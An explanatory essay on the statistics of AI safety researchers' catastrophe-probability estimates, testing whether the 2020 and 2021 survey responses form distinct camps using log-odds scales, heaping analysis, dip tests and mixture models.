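# What surveys show about the distribution of AI safety researchers' catastrophe estimates

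## What it means for estimates to fall into groups, and how to test for it

AI safety researchers work on keeping advanced AI from doing serious harm. Many of them think AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, but they disagree a great deal about how likely this is. The probability a person assigns to it is their catastrophe estimate, often called "p(doom)". Since 2020, several teams have surveyed safety researchers about their estimates. The teams worded their questions differently, so 10% in one survey may not mean quite the same thing as 10% in another.

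Readers usually see the results as a single average, which doesn't show whether the estimates fall into groups. A mean of 30% can come from a group in which nearly everyone says close to 30%, or from one in which half say 5% and half say 55%. In the second case, nobody's estimate is near 30%, and the thing to explain is a division within the field. The shape of the distribution therefore matters independently of its centre and of whether any of the answers are right.

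The surveys could show distinct camps, one broad spread, or too little data to tell. If safety researchers form distinct camps, their answers should cluster around two or more values, with few in between. The clusters should still appear in a larger sample or a redrawn chart, and the camp a researcher belongs to should correlate with something besides their estimate, such as their employer or their view of how fast AI will advance. If researchers form one broad spread, their answers should run from low to high without a real break, probably with a long tail, and any gaps should fill up as more people reply. If the data are too thin, a peak might disappear when an analyst removes three answers or widens the bars of a chart, and the people who never replied could have filled a gap or deepened it. In that case, camps might still exist, but the surveys couldn't establish whether they do.

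### Spread, skew, modes and camps

Catastrophe estimates can be widely spread and skewed without falling into groups, but discussions often confuse these properties. Take ten invented answers: 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%. The spread is wide, since the highest answer is ninety times the lowest. The distribution is also right-skewed, meaning that most answers are low and a long tail of high ones pulls the mean (18.8%) well above the median (5%). But the answers thin out as the numbers rise, with nothing to suggest two groups. A survey that reports only "estimates from 1% to 90%" or "a mean almost four times the median" therefore gives no evidence of a division.

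A mode is a local peak in the distribution, where answers are more common than at nearby values on either side. Statisticians call a distribution with one peak unimodal, one with two peaks bimodal and one with several multimodal. A camp is a group of people who share a view, and two camps can easily produce a distribution with only one peak.

Two groups can have clearly different averages without producing two peaks in the combined data. Human height is the classic example. In *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002) examined US survey data for people in their twenties. Men averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, each with a standard deviation of a little under 3 inches, and the combined distribution had a single peak rather than the two that textbooks had long described.

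In the simplest case, an equal mixture of two normal distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation has two peaks if and only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. Schilling and colleagues prove this using the shape of a bell curve, which bends downward within one standard deviation of its mean, like the top of a hill, and upward further out. If the means are less than two standard deviations apart, the midpoint between them lies within one standard deviation of both, so both curves bend downward there and so does their sum. Because the mixture is symmetric, the midpoint must then be a peak. If the means are more than two standard deviations apart, both curves bend upward at the midpoint, which becomes the bottom of a valley with a peak on each side.

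Just past the threshold of 2 standard deviations, the dip between the two peaks is shallow. It becomes deep enough to notice in a chart, about 36% below the peaks, when the groups are roughly 3 standard deviations apart. Groups of unequal size must be further apart to produce two peaks at all. The threshold rises to about 2.4 standard deviations for a 40–60 split and about 2.7 for a 30–70 split.

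The rule requires camps to be far apart before two peaks appear, so a single peak in a survey of catastrophe estimates does not rule out separate camps. Suppose two camps of equal size have median estimates of 5% and 40%. People within each camp also disagree, so that the middle two-thirds of estimates run from about 1% to 19% in the first camp and from about 13% to 75% in the second. On the log-odds scale, which the next part explains, both camps can be bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.5. Their centres are then 2.5 units apart, short of the 3 that two peaks would require, so the pooled answers form one hump even though the camps' medians differ by a factor of eight.

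A survey can also show a peak where no group shares a view. Some people answer 50% when they mean they have no idea, and enough of these answers will create a peak at 50%.

### The number of peaks depends on the scale

Charts of catastrophe estimates usually show probability on a scale from 0% to 100%. The main alternative is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes about 1, 95% becomes about 3, and 1% becomes about −4.6. The log-odds scale spreads out estimates near 0% and 100%, which the probability scale squeezes together. It is useful because under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a person's new log-odds equal their old log-odds plus a number that measures the strength of the evidence. The distance between two people in log-odds is therefore the amount of evidence that would bring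 one to the other's view.

Moving from one scale to the other can create or remove peaks without changing a single answer. Let the log-odds of a group's answers follow a normal distribution centred on 0, so that the median answer is 50%. On the log-odds scale there is one peak, whatever the standard deviation. To get the curve on the probability scale, divide the height of the bell curve at each point by p(1−p), which corrects for the squeezing. With σ for the standard deviation of the log-odds, setting the slope of the new curve to zero gives the condition

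ln(p/(1−p)) = σ²(2p − 1).

p = 50% always satisfies the equation, because both sides are then zero. When σ² is 2 or less, this is the only solution and the curve has one peak. When σ² is greater than 2, two more solutions appear, one on each side, and 50% becomes a trough instead of a peak. A standard deviation of 1 gives a single peak at 50%. A standard deviation of 2 gives peaks near 2% and 98%, each almost twice as high as the trough between them.

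If a group's estimates form one bell curve in log-odds, centred on 50%, they can still show two peaks, near 2% and 98%, when plotted as probabilities. With a standard deviation of 2, about 19% of the group have log-odds between 0 and 1, and only 4.4% have log-odds between 3 and 4. But the band from 0 to 1 covers 23 percentage points (50% to 73%), while the band from 3 to 4 covers fewer than three (95.3% to 98.2%). The upper band therefore holds more people per percentage point, about 1.5% of the group against 0.8%. This concentration, mirrored at the low end, produces the two peaks. A reader who saw only the probability chart might wrongly conclude that the field had split into optimists and pessimists.

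A histogram can just as easily hide separate groups. If one group of people answers about 0.01% and another about 1%, a histogram with bars ten percentage points wide puts both in its lowest bar, where they look like one group who think the risk is small. But the two groups are 4.6 apart in log-odds, the same distance as between 1% and 50%.

The right scale depends on the purpose. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention may care about expected losses, which rise in proportion to the probability itself, so 0.01% and 1% are close together while 1% and 50% are far apart. Someone who wants to know how differently two people read the evidence has good reason to use log-odds. But an answer of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, so the analyst must drop it or replace it with a probability close to 0% or 100%, and a handful of replaced zeros will form a small peak wherever the analyst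 puts them. A claim of bimodality needs a stated scale, and it is stronger if it holds on both. A range with no answers in it stays empty on every scale, though it may look wide on one and narrow on the other.

A disagreement on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed, shows that whether estimates fall into groups can affect what we conclude about the people who gave them. The post *Various AI doom pathways and how likely they are* pointed to a poll on extinction from AI whose answers seemed to cluster at the low and high ends. The post calls this a "strong bi-modal distribution" and concludes that people must be using fundamentally different methods, because small disagreements about various probabilities would have produced a normal distribution.

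A commenter under the post disputed that the estimates fall into groups, judging the results consistent with a single normal distribution in log-odds, with a mean of about −2.5 (a probability of 8%) and a standard deviation of about 5. The poll offered four answer ranges, and the two outer ones are unbounded in log-odds. A range of 0–1%, for example, includes one in a million and every smaller probability. If opinion is very uncertain, a single broad distribution will put much of its weight in the outer ranges simply because they are wider.

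Cutting that same distribution at 1%, 10% and 50%, for example, produces four ranges that hold about 34%, 19%, 17% and 31% of the answers. The chart then has two tall outer bars and two short inner ones, even though the answers form only one group.

The post's reasoning about small disagreements has another problem. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen in turn. Someone who gives each a 40% chance arrives at 1% overall, while someone who gives each an 80% chance arrives at 33%. Because moderate differences at each step multiply, they produce a long right tail on the probability scale rather than a bell curve. The absence of a bell curve is therefore not evidence that people used different methods.

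The commenter's fit shows that one broad spread could have produced the poll results, but it doesn't rule out two camps. The four shares must add up to 100%, so only three can vary freely, and a normal distribution with an adjustable mean and standard deviation will come near many such sets. The poll is also weak evidence about safety researchers, because the post gives neither the counts nor a description of the respondents.

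### Round numbers and the width of the bars

People asked for a probability usually give a round number such as 10% or 50%, rather than 13% or 47%. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010) describes rounding as reporting one value whenever the real number lies in some interval. It finds strong evidence of rounding in the Health and Retirement Study, a large US survey that asks people for the percent chance of future events. Statisticians call the resulting concentration of answers on round numbers heaping. Heaping can be extreme. In the survey that *The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life* analyses, people rated their own health on a numerical scale, and 89% of the scores ended in 0 and another 9% ended in 5.

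Many people round probabilities more coarsely in the middle of the scale than near 0 and 100. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, found that about half of the respondents in the Health and Retirement Study did this, and only about 5% did the reverse. Someone with a low catastrophe estimate may well choose among 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, while someone in the middle chooses among 30%, 40% and 50%, or just answers 50%. A reported 50% could mean anything between 49.5% and 50.5%, or anything between 37.5% and 62.5%, depending on how coarsely that person rounds, which surveys seldom record.

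When many answers pile up at a popular value, the heap can look like a mode. Schilling and colleagues examined a photograph of University of Connecticut students lined up by height, which others had published as an example of bimodality. They traced most of the two-peaked look to heaps at popular heights such as five foot ten and six feet. In another class, where the men wrote down their own heights, the spike at six feet was too large for chance, and it looked as if men an inch or two shorter had reported their height as six feet. Converting probability estimates to log-odds does not remove heaps, since a heap at 10% moves to −2.2 but stays just as tall.

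Drawing a histogram also requires choosing how wide to make the bars. The table shows how many of twenty invented answers fall in each bar at three different widths. The answers are one each of 1%, 2%, 60%, 70% and 90%, two each of 20% and 30%, three of 5%, and four each of 10% and 50%. An answer on a boundary goes into the higher bar.

| Width of bars | Answers in each bar, from lowest to highest | Peaks |
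|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5, 4, 2, 2, 0, 4, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 |
| 20 points | 9, 4, 4, 2, 1 | 1 |
| 25 points | 11, 2, 6, 1 | 2 |

The same twenty answers can show one, two or three peaks, depending on how the histogram divides the scale into bars. The rule for answers on the boundary between two bars also matters, because catastrophe estimates tend to fall exactly on the boundaries. If an answer of 10% were counted in the lower bar, four of the twenty answers would move.

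Some surveys let respondents choose only from preset ranges, which can hide whether their estimates fall into groups. A commenter on the prediction-market site Manifold Markets described an informal poll in an AI safety channel at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference. The 58 respondents could pick only ranges 20 points wide, and about half picked the lowest. The commenter got a mean of 32% by counting everyone at the middle of their range, but suspected that most people in the lowest range meant something near zero. If everyone in that range meant 1%, the mean would fall by four or five points. The wide ranges obscure the shape of the distribution even more, because the estimates in the lowest range could form one group or several, and the poll can't show which.

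Chance alone can make a single group look like two. Schilling and colleagues cite a 1964 experiment that drew twelve histograms, each of 50 random numbers from a single bell curve. About eight of the twelve were irregular enough to look bimodal.

### What the statistical tests compare

Since the eye is unreliable, statisticians have developed formal tests for the number of peaks. The best known is the dip test, from Hartigan and Hartigan's *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (1985). The analyst sorts the answers, without grouping them into bars, and draws a staircase that starts at 0 and rises by 1/n at each of the n answers, so its height at any point is the share of answers at or below that point. If a distribution has one peak, its cumulative curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. A computer finds the curve of this form that stays closest to the staircase, and the largest vertical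 gap between the two is the dip. A small dip means that some one-peaked distribution matches the answers well.

The usual way to judge whether a dip is large is to draw many random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, which is flat, and record how often their dips are at least as large as the one observed. Hartigan and Hartigan chose the uniform distribution because, in large samples, random bumps are more likely to look like separate peaks when the distribution is flat than when it has any other one-peaked shape. This choice makes false alarms rare, but it also means the test can miss real groups. *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass* (2016) calls this calibration extremely conservative and describes a later one, by Cheng and Hall, that accounts for how sharp the peak is.

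A large dip is evidence against a single peak, but a small dip is not evidence for one. R Documentation's *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality* gives unimodality as the starting assumption, which the test can only reject or fail to reject. Failing to reject it means little in a small survey. In an example supplied with the software in Maechler's *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*, the test usually misses two groups of 50 whose means are three standard deviations apart. With 31,000 data points, *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* found that a separation of about 2.4 standard deviations was enough for detection.

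Tied answers can also have the opposite effect, making the dip test detect spurious peaks. The cumulative curve of a distribution with one peak can jump only at that peak. Suppose a fifth of the respondents answer exactly 10% and another fifth answer exactly 50%. The staircase jumps by 0.2 at both places. The curve can match one jump if its peak is there, but it must pass the other without jumping, so it misses the staircase by at least 0.1. Random samples of 50 from a flat distribution rarely have a dip that large, so the test will probably reject a single peak, possibly only because respondents rounded their answers. Maechler's software includes an extreme example in which the test returns a p-value of zero for just four answers, 0, 0, 1 and 1.

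The R package in *Multimode* (2018) handles ties by adding small random shifts to the data before it runs the excess mass test. This test is closely related to the dip test, and its statistic for one peak is exactly twice the dip. Tiny shifts break the ties but leave the heaps in place. Shifts as wide as the rounding, which would turn a 10% into some number between 5% and 15%, flatten the heaps but add detail that the respondents never gave. Repeating the test over many sets of shifts at least shows whether the result depends on the particular shifts used.

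Silverman (1981), in *On a Test for Multimodality Based on Kernel Density Estimates*, analysed a test in which the analyst places a small bell curve on every answer and adds the curves together. Narrow curves add up to a row of spikes, which merge as the curves widen until only one peak is left. The smallest width that leaves at most one peak is called the critical bandwidth. A large value is evidence of more than one peak, because it took heavy smoothing to remove the others. To judge whether the value is large, the analyst takes the total curve at the critical bandwidth, rescales it to match the variance of the data, draws many new samples from it, and counts how often they need more smoothing than the real answers did. The same steps can test two peaks against three, or any other number, whereas the dip test can only test one peak against more than one.

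The effect of heaps on this test follows from the two-standard-deviation rule. If half of a group says 10% and half says 50%, smoothing turns the answers into an equal mix of two bell curves 40 points apart, and the peaks merge only when the smoothing width reaches 20 points. Rounding to multiples of 5 would do little harm, because a modest width merges peaks that close together. If people tend to skip from 20% to 50%, filling the gap takes a lot of smoothing. The simulated samples also come from a smooth curve and contain no ties, so they aren't strictly comparable with the survey answers. Silverman's theory assumes a smooth underlying density, and heaped answers do not come from one. Silverman also noted that the test may be conservative, so its errors need not all be in the same direction.

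Both tests look for peaks, but the height example showed that camps need not have peaks. Analysts can look for the camps directly with a mixture model. They fit a single normal distribution to the answers, then a weighted sum of two, and check whether the fit improves enough to justify the extra complexity. The single normal has two adjustable numbers, its mean and its standard deviation. The weighted sum has five, which are the mean and standard deviation of each curve and the share of people in the first. Because the five-number model always fits at least as well, analysts penalize extra numbers, commonly with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). It equals k·ln(n) − 2·ln(L), where k is the number of adjustable numbers, n is the number of answers and L is the probability density that the fitted model gives to the data. Analysts prefer the model with the lower BIC. With 50 answers, the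 three extra numbers add 11.7 points, so two curves are preferred only if they lower −2·ln(L) by more than that. In genetics, *KitBase Expanded* applies the method to the sizes of DNA deletions in rice and counts a BIC difference of more than 10 points as strong evidence for two components.

A mixture model can in principle find two groups in a distribution with a single peak, which neither the dip test nor Silverman's test can do. But it assumes that each group is bell-shaped, which causes problems with catastrophe estimates. Suppose everyone belongs to one group with a median estimate of 10%, and the log-odds of their estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On the probability scale, this group has one peak, at about 4%, and a tail that runs past 40%. A single bell curve fits badly because it is symmetric, and it even assigns some probability to answers below zero.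 Two curves fit much better, a narrow one over the low answers and a wide one over the tail, so with enough data BIC will choose two components even though there is only one group. Fitted to the log-odds of the same answers, the model would settle on one component. Skeptric's *Dip Statistic for Multimodality* warns that mixture results are sensitive to the choice of model in general, and with skewed answers the choice of scale can determine how many groups the model finds.

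Skew also makes a popular shortcut, the bimodality coefficient, unreliable. The coefficient combines skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers usually read anything above 0.555, the value for a flat distribution, as a sign of two peaks. *The Affective Ising Model*, a study of how people's moods change over time, notes that heavily skewed distributions can also score high. For example, a distribution that is highest at 0% and falls steadily to 100%, with a density proportional to (1−p)² and a mean of 25%, has a coefficient of 0.56. It would therefore count as bimodal, although it has only one peak and is close to what the one-broad-spread reading would predict for a field of moderately worried people. *Good things peak in pairs* recommends using the coefficient together with the dip test and trusting the result mainly when the two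 agree.

Ties create one more difficulty for mixture models. If several people give exactly the same answer, the fitting procedure can keep narrowing one of the curves around that value, which improves the apparent fit without limit. Setting a minimum width prevents this, but it is better to treat every answer as an interval, so that a reported 10% is scored by the probability the model gives to the whole range between, say, 7.5% and 12.5%. The analyst still has to guess how coarsely people rounded, and can run the comparison with both narrow and wide intervals. If it favors two components with one width but not the other, there isn't enough data to decide.

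## The 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent an online questionnaire to 135 people who work on AI safety or AI governance (the policies and institutions that steer how AI develops), and 75 (56%) replied. They published part of the results in June 2021 in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They had invited independent researchers and staff at leading organisations, twelve of which they name. Four are university centres, namely the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown. The others are Mila (a machine-learning institute in Montreal), AI Impacts, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Future of Life Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Machine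 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Partnership on AI and the funder Open Philanthropy. They did not survey staff at OpenAI or DeepMind. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, whose staff tend to be among the most pessimistic, so the results would barely reflect views concentrated there.

The published report is about how a catastrophe might happen rather than how likely one is. The team also asked for overall probability estimates, and Clarke later posted the averages in a comment on another survey.

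The questionnaire followed the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. A catastrophe counted as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes an AI takeover, a war that would not have happened without AI, and a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls far short of its potential. It also includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a safe, advanced AI would have prevented had one been built by then. The team meant to include such cases but didn't say so explicitly, and one respondent, commenting under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, remembered being unsure whether to count them. Clarke also thought some people might have read "existential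 catastrophe" as meaning only extinction. Two researchers with the same view of the future could therefore have given quite different estimates.

The team asked for the probability of such a catastrophe at any time, the probability within 50 years, and the probability if three communities did no further work on AI safety and governance. These communities were longtermists, who think improving the far future is a moral priority; effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good; and rationalists, whose community grew up around LessWrong.

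| Existential catastrophe due to AI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 10% | 23% |
| Within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| If the three communities did no further work | 25% | 32% |

For a catastrophe at any time, the mean is more than twice the median, so the answers are right-skewed. At least half of the respondents said 10% or less, so the upper half must have averaged at least 36% to bring the overall mean to 23%. A sizeable minority, not just one or two people, must have given high estimates, because changing one of the 75 answers from 10% to 100% would raise the mean by only 1.2 points.

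The mean and median don't show whether that minority forms a second peak. Suppose ten people answer 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 50% and 90%. Their median is 10%, their mean is 23%, and their answers become sparser at higher values. If ten other people answer 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 55%, 60% and 60%, the median and mean are the same, but the answers form two clusters, with none between 10% and 55%.

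The estimates for a world without the three communities' work also can't show whether the answers form one broad spread or two camps. Their median is 15 points higher than for the world as it is, and their mean is 9 points higher. One broad spread could produce roughly this pattern. If the original answers follow a single bell curve in log-odds with a median of 10%, a standard deviation of about 2.4 gives the reported mean of 23%. Tripling everyone's odds then raises the median to 25% and the mean to about 36%, not far above the reported 32%. Two camps could also produce this pattern if the optimists raised their estimates a lot and the pessimists barely changed theirs.

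The team published only an abbreviated report, without a histogram to show how the answers were distributed. The blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which discusses the unpublished full paper, adds that individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%. AI Impacts' 2023 catalogue of such surveys, *AI Risk Surveys*, still relied on the abbreviated report and listed no fuller results. Neither the full paper nor a histogram seems to have come out since. The team had promised respondents that only its three members would see the raw answers, so outside analysts can't test them for separate peaks.

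### The list of possible answers

Respondents picked a probability from a list of 33 options: 0.0001%, 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, every whole percentage from 1% to 10%, and every multiple of 5% from 15% to 100%. Fourteen of the options were below 10%, and only two were above 90%.

The team used a list because an adviser had told them that people reason poorly about very small probabilities when they have to supply the number themselves. The same adviser warned against sliders because people like to move a slider away from its starting position in the centre, which can create an artificial bimodal distribution that a list avoids.

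Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee who ran another survey in 2021, argued that this list could pull answers down. He said the team had offered many fine gradations at the low end and few at the high end, which signalled that low answers were more normal. The low options also came first, so people might start from 0.0001% and adjust upward. On his screen, he had to scroll down three pages to reach answers as high as 65%. He doubted that the order mattered much, though, and thought the uneven gradations were the bigger problem.

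His main point is plausible. The middle option on the list is 20%, and 22 options are below 50% but only 10 are above it. Someone with no firm estimate who assumes that typical answers are near the middle would choose a figure well below 50%. But no comparison group saw a different list, so the size of the effect is unknown. The list is one of several possible reasons the estimates were lower than those in Bensinger's survey.

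A downward pull might affect some people more than others, which would change the shape of the distribution. If the list lowered uncertain people's estimates from 40% to 20% while committed pessimists stayed at 80%, it would thin out the middle and could create a gap that isn't present in people's actual views. If it mainly lowered the pessimists' estimates, it could hide a real gap.

The list also guaranteed some heaping, since anyone who thought 12% had to choose 10% or 15%. This probably did little harm in the middle of the scale, where most people round to multiples of 5 or 10 anyway. The list may even have reduced heaping there, because it showed 35% and 45% as prominently as 50%, and respondents may have chosen them more often than if they had typed their own answers.

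The problem is worse near 100%. The options included 2% but not 98%, so someone whose estimate was 98% had to choose 95% or 100%. The respondent who answered 100% may have meant 99%. On the log-odds scale, the options run from −13.8 at the bottom to 2.9 at 95%, the last option before 100%. The list could therefore separate several groups of optimists but had no separate options for people whose estimates were 96%, 99% and 99.9%.

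### What the scenario questions suggest about camps

The published results come from a different set of questions, in which the team asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and to say how likely each listed explanation was.

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of taking over the world. The team called this "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's book.
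- Many AI systems accidentally learn to seek influence, and humanity goes extinct or permanently loses all influence over the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- Humans fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.
- Something else happens.

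The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "something else". Although these medians are similar, individuals disagreed widely. Clarke and colleagues report that every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and that 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios.

Clarke and colleagues considered an extreme case in which researchers split into six equal camps, each putting 100% on a different scenario. The average distance from the mean would then be about 28 percentage points for every scenario. The actual figures were between 9 and 18 points, so the field wasn't polarised to that degree. Milder camps remain possible. If six equal camps each put 50% on their own scenario and 10% on each of the others, the average distance would be about 11 points, which is within the observed range.

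There is somewhat better evidence that no large group of researchers believes in the Superintelligence scenario. Three-quarters of respondents gave it a probability of 20% or less, and 69% said they had lowered their estimate since entering the field. The survey team noted that people may have lowered it only because other scenarios now seemed more likely to happen first.

Bensinger asked whether people who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another. Clarke replied with the correlations and described them as weak. Weak correlations are evidence against a split in the field between one camp worried about AI systems taking control and another worried about humans doing harm with AI. With such a split, the three scenarios in which AI systems take control would be strongly correlated with each other and negatively correlated with war and misuse.

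We can learn much less from them about a larger number of camps. In the extreme case with six equal camps, each camp puts 100% on a different scenario. For any one scenario, a sixth of the answers are 1 and the rest are 0, so the variance is 5/36. Nobody gives 1 to both scenarios in any pair, so the covariance between them is −1/36. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, which is only −0.2.

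A population without camps can produce the same correlation. The six probabilities should add up to 100%, so a person who gives more to one scenario has less left for the others. If each probability has variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the variance of their total is 6σ² + 30ρσ². The total never changes, so its variance is zero and ρ must again be −0.2. We should therefore expect weak correlations both from complete polarisation into six camps and from no camps at all.

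The team had also asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, and Clarke said the correlations might have been stronger without this rule. A more basic limitation is that all the scenario questions assume a catastrophe has happened, so two people can agree exactly on the likely causes while one puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and the other at 80%. Knowing whether people who favour a particular scenario also give higher overall estimates would be more useful, but the team did not publish that comparison.

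According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in government and policy were slightly more concerned about war and misuse, while people in technical work were slightly more concerned about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. The post gives the difference as something like 10% against 15%, read off a graph. We would expect a link like this if researchers were divided into camps, but a difference this small could also arise if their views formed one broad spread and each person paid slightly more attention to the risks they study.

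Respondents were also unsure of their answers. On a scale from 0 (picked answers at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds for a fair die), their median confidence was 2. People in strong camps would normally be more confident than that, although someone can be confident that the overall risk is high without knowing which scenario is most likely. If the overall estimates were just as uncertain, real camps would also be harder to detect. A person who says 10% one week and 30% the next will sometimes fall between two groups, and enough people like that would fill the gap.

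## The 2021 survey of long-term AI risk researchers

In May 2021, nine months after Clarke and colleagues ran their survey, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a much shorter one to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 (38%) replied. Clarke and colleagues had released only summary figures for their overall estimates, but Bensinger published every answer in an anonymized spreadsheet, so anyone can check whether the answers fall into groups.

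He asked two questions about the chance that the future turns out to be worth "drastically less than it could have been". The research question was how likely this is as a result of humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research. The misalignment question was how likely it is as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

A note explained the research question with a thought experiment. Respondents were to compare our future with the future of a world as similar as possible to ours, except that it puts a huge effort into technical safety, for example by having ten thousand top researchers work on it for 200 years before anyone builds human-level AI. Someone who thinks even that effort might fail should give a lower answer to the research question than to the misalignment question. Of the 43 people who gave a single number for each question,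 29 gave a lower answer to the research question, nine gave the same answer to both, and five gave a higher answer to the research question.

Bensinger sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives passed it on at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and Open Philanthropy. The figure of 117 is approximate. At OpenAI, for example, the survey went to a chat channel with 85 members, and Bensinger relied on a colleague's guess about how many of them worked on long-term AI topics. No respondent gave DeepMind as their employer.

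Answers to the research question had a mean of 30% and a median of 20%, and answers to the misalignment question had a mean of 40% and a median of 30%. Both sets are right-skewed, but less so than in 2020, when the mean was more than twice the median.

### The individual answers

One respondent gave ranges, 10% to 50% for the research question and 10% to 90% for the misalignment question, because their estimates kept shifting between those limits. The other 43 pairs of answers run from about 2% to 98% on both questions. In the tables below, an answer on the boundary between two ranges goes into the higher one.

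| Probability | Research question | Misalignment question |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 6 | 4 |
| 10–20% | 14 | 10 |
| 20–30% | 10 | 3 |
| 30–40% | 1 | 6 |
| 40–50% | 1 | 2 |
| 50–60% | 2 | 6 |
| 60–70% | 3 | 3 |
| 70–80% | 1 | 3 |
| 80–90% | 2 | 1 |
| 90–100% | 3 | 5 |

Answers to the research question are the better evidence that respondents formed two groups. Thirty-one people answered 30% or less, twelve answered 48% or more, and nobody answered in between. But an 18-point gap can more easily arise by chance when only a dozen people are spread over the upper half of the scale, and the only respondent who gave a range covered the whole gap.

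The gap also disappears on the misalignment question, which the same people answered and which covers a closely related subject. Three people gave 35% or 40%, and no two neighbouring answers are more than ten points apart. Of the 18 people who gave 50% or more on this question, six were among the 31 in the lower group on the research question. If the gap separated two camps with different views of AI risk, we would expect fewer people to move between them when the question changed slightly.

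The four apparent peaks in the misalignment column are mostly due to respondents choosing round numbers. Five people answered exactly 10%, five 30% and five 50%. About three-quarters of the answers to each question are multiples of 5%, even though respondents could enter any number. With bars 20 percentage points wide, the counts for the misalignment question are 14, 9, 8, 6 and 6, so they fall and then level off with no second peak. The counts for the research question are 20, 11, 3, 4 and 5, which still rise slightly at the top end.

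The log-odds scale gives a somewhat different picture.

| Log-odds | Equivalent probability | Research question | Misalignment question |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −3 | 1.8–4.7% | 2 | 2 |
| −3 to −2 | 4.7–12% | 14 | 7 |
| −2 to −1 | 12–27% | 14 | 8 |
| −1 to 0 | 27–50% | 2 | 8 |
| 0 to 1 | 50–73% | 6 | 12 |
| 1 to 2 | 73–88% | 2 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | 88–95% | 1 | 3 |
| 3 to 4 | 95–98% | 2 | 2 |

Answers to the research question still show a dip, with two between 27% and 50% and six between 50% and 73%. Answers to the misalignment question now have their main peak just above 50% and a small one near the top. The main peak is there partly because the five answers of exactly 50%, which fall on a boundary, are counted in the range above it. Counting them in the range below would move the peak there. Bars two units wide remove every secondary peak, giving counts of 16, 16, 8 and 3 for the research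 question and 9, 16, 13 and 5 for the misalignment question.

A mixture model can test for two groups without relying on histogram bars. On the log-odds scale, the answers to the misalignment question have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.7, and a single bell curve fits them well. Adding a second curve lowers −2·ln(L) by only about 5 points. With 43 answers, the drop must exceed 11.3 points for two curves to have a lower BIC than one. For the research question, the drop is about 13 points, provided neither curve can shrink onto the ten people who answered exactly 10%. Two curves therefore have the lower BIC there, but only by about 2 points.

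Even that weak preference isn't clear evidence of a camp of pessimists. In one of the best fits, the second curve is centred near 75% and contains a little over a quarter of the respondents. In another that fits almost equally well, the second curve is centred near 54%, and its middle two-thirds runs from about 13% to 91%. That curve would describe people whose views are scattered over most of the scale, alongside a tighter group at 10% to 20%.

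On the probability scale, BIC for the research question is more than 30 points better with two curves than with one, but skew alone can produce the same result. The dip test wouldn't be conclusive either, because ten of the 43 answers are exactly 10% and six are exactly 20%, and these repeated values would affect its result.

The comments Bensinger quoted in his write-up give a more pessimistic impression than the spreadsheet does. He noticed that people with high estimates tended to leave more substantial comments. Of the 19 people he quoted with their estimates, 13 had given at least one answer of 50% or more, compared with 18 of all 43.

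### Differences between organisations

Twenty-seven respondents named an employer. The table lists everyone's answers to the misalignment question, leaving out the person who gave ranges.

| Affiliation | Answers (%) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 66, 70, 70, 96, 98 | 70% |
| OpenAI | 2, 10, 22, 30, 30, 30 | 26% |
| FHI | 10, 10, 10, 12, 15, 15, 40, 50, 50, 56 | 15% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 15, 63 | 39% |
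| Open Philanthropy | 6, 35, 50, 50 | 42.5% |
| None given | 3, 5, 10, 18, 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 92, 95 | 35% |

The five MIRI respondents had a mean estimate of 80%. The 22 people who named another employer had a mean of 27.8% and a median of 26%, and the 16 who named no employer had a mean of 44.6%.

Every MIRI answer is higher than every answer from someone who named another employer. If estimates were unrelated to employer, the chance of five people from one organisation taking the top five places out of 27 would be about 1 in 80,000. A forum reader had singled out MIRI before Bensinger released the results, predicting a mean of about 40% from MIRI and 7% from everyone else on the research question. The actual means were 70% and 19%.

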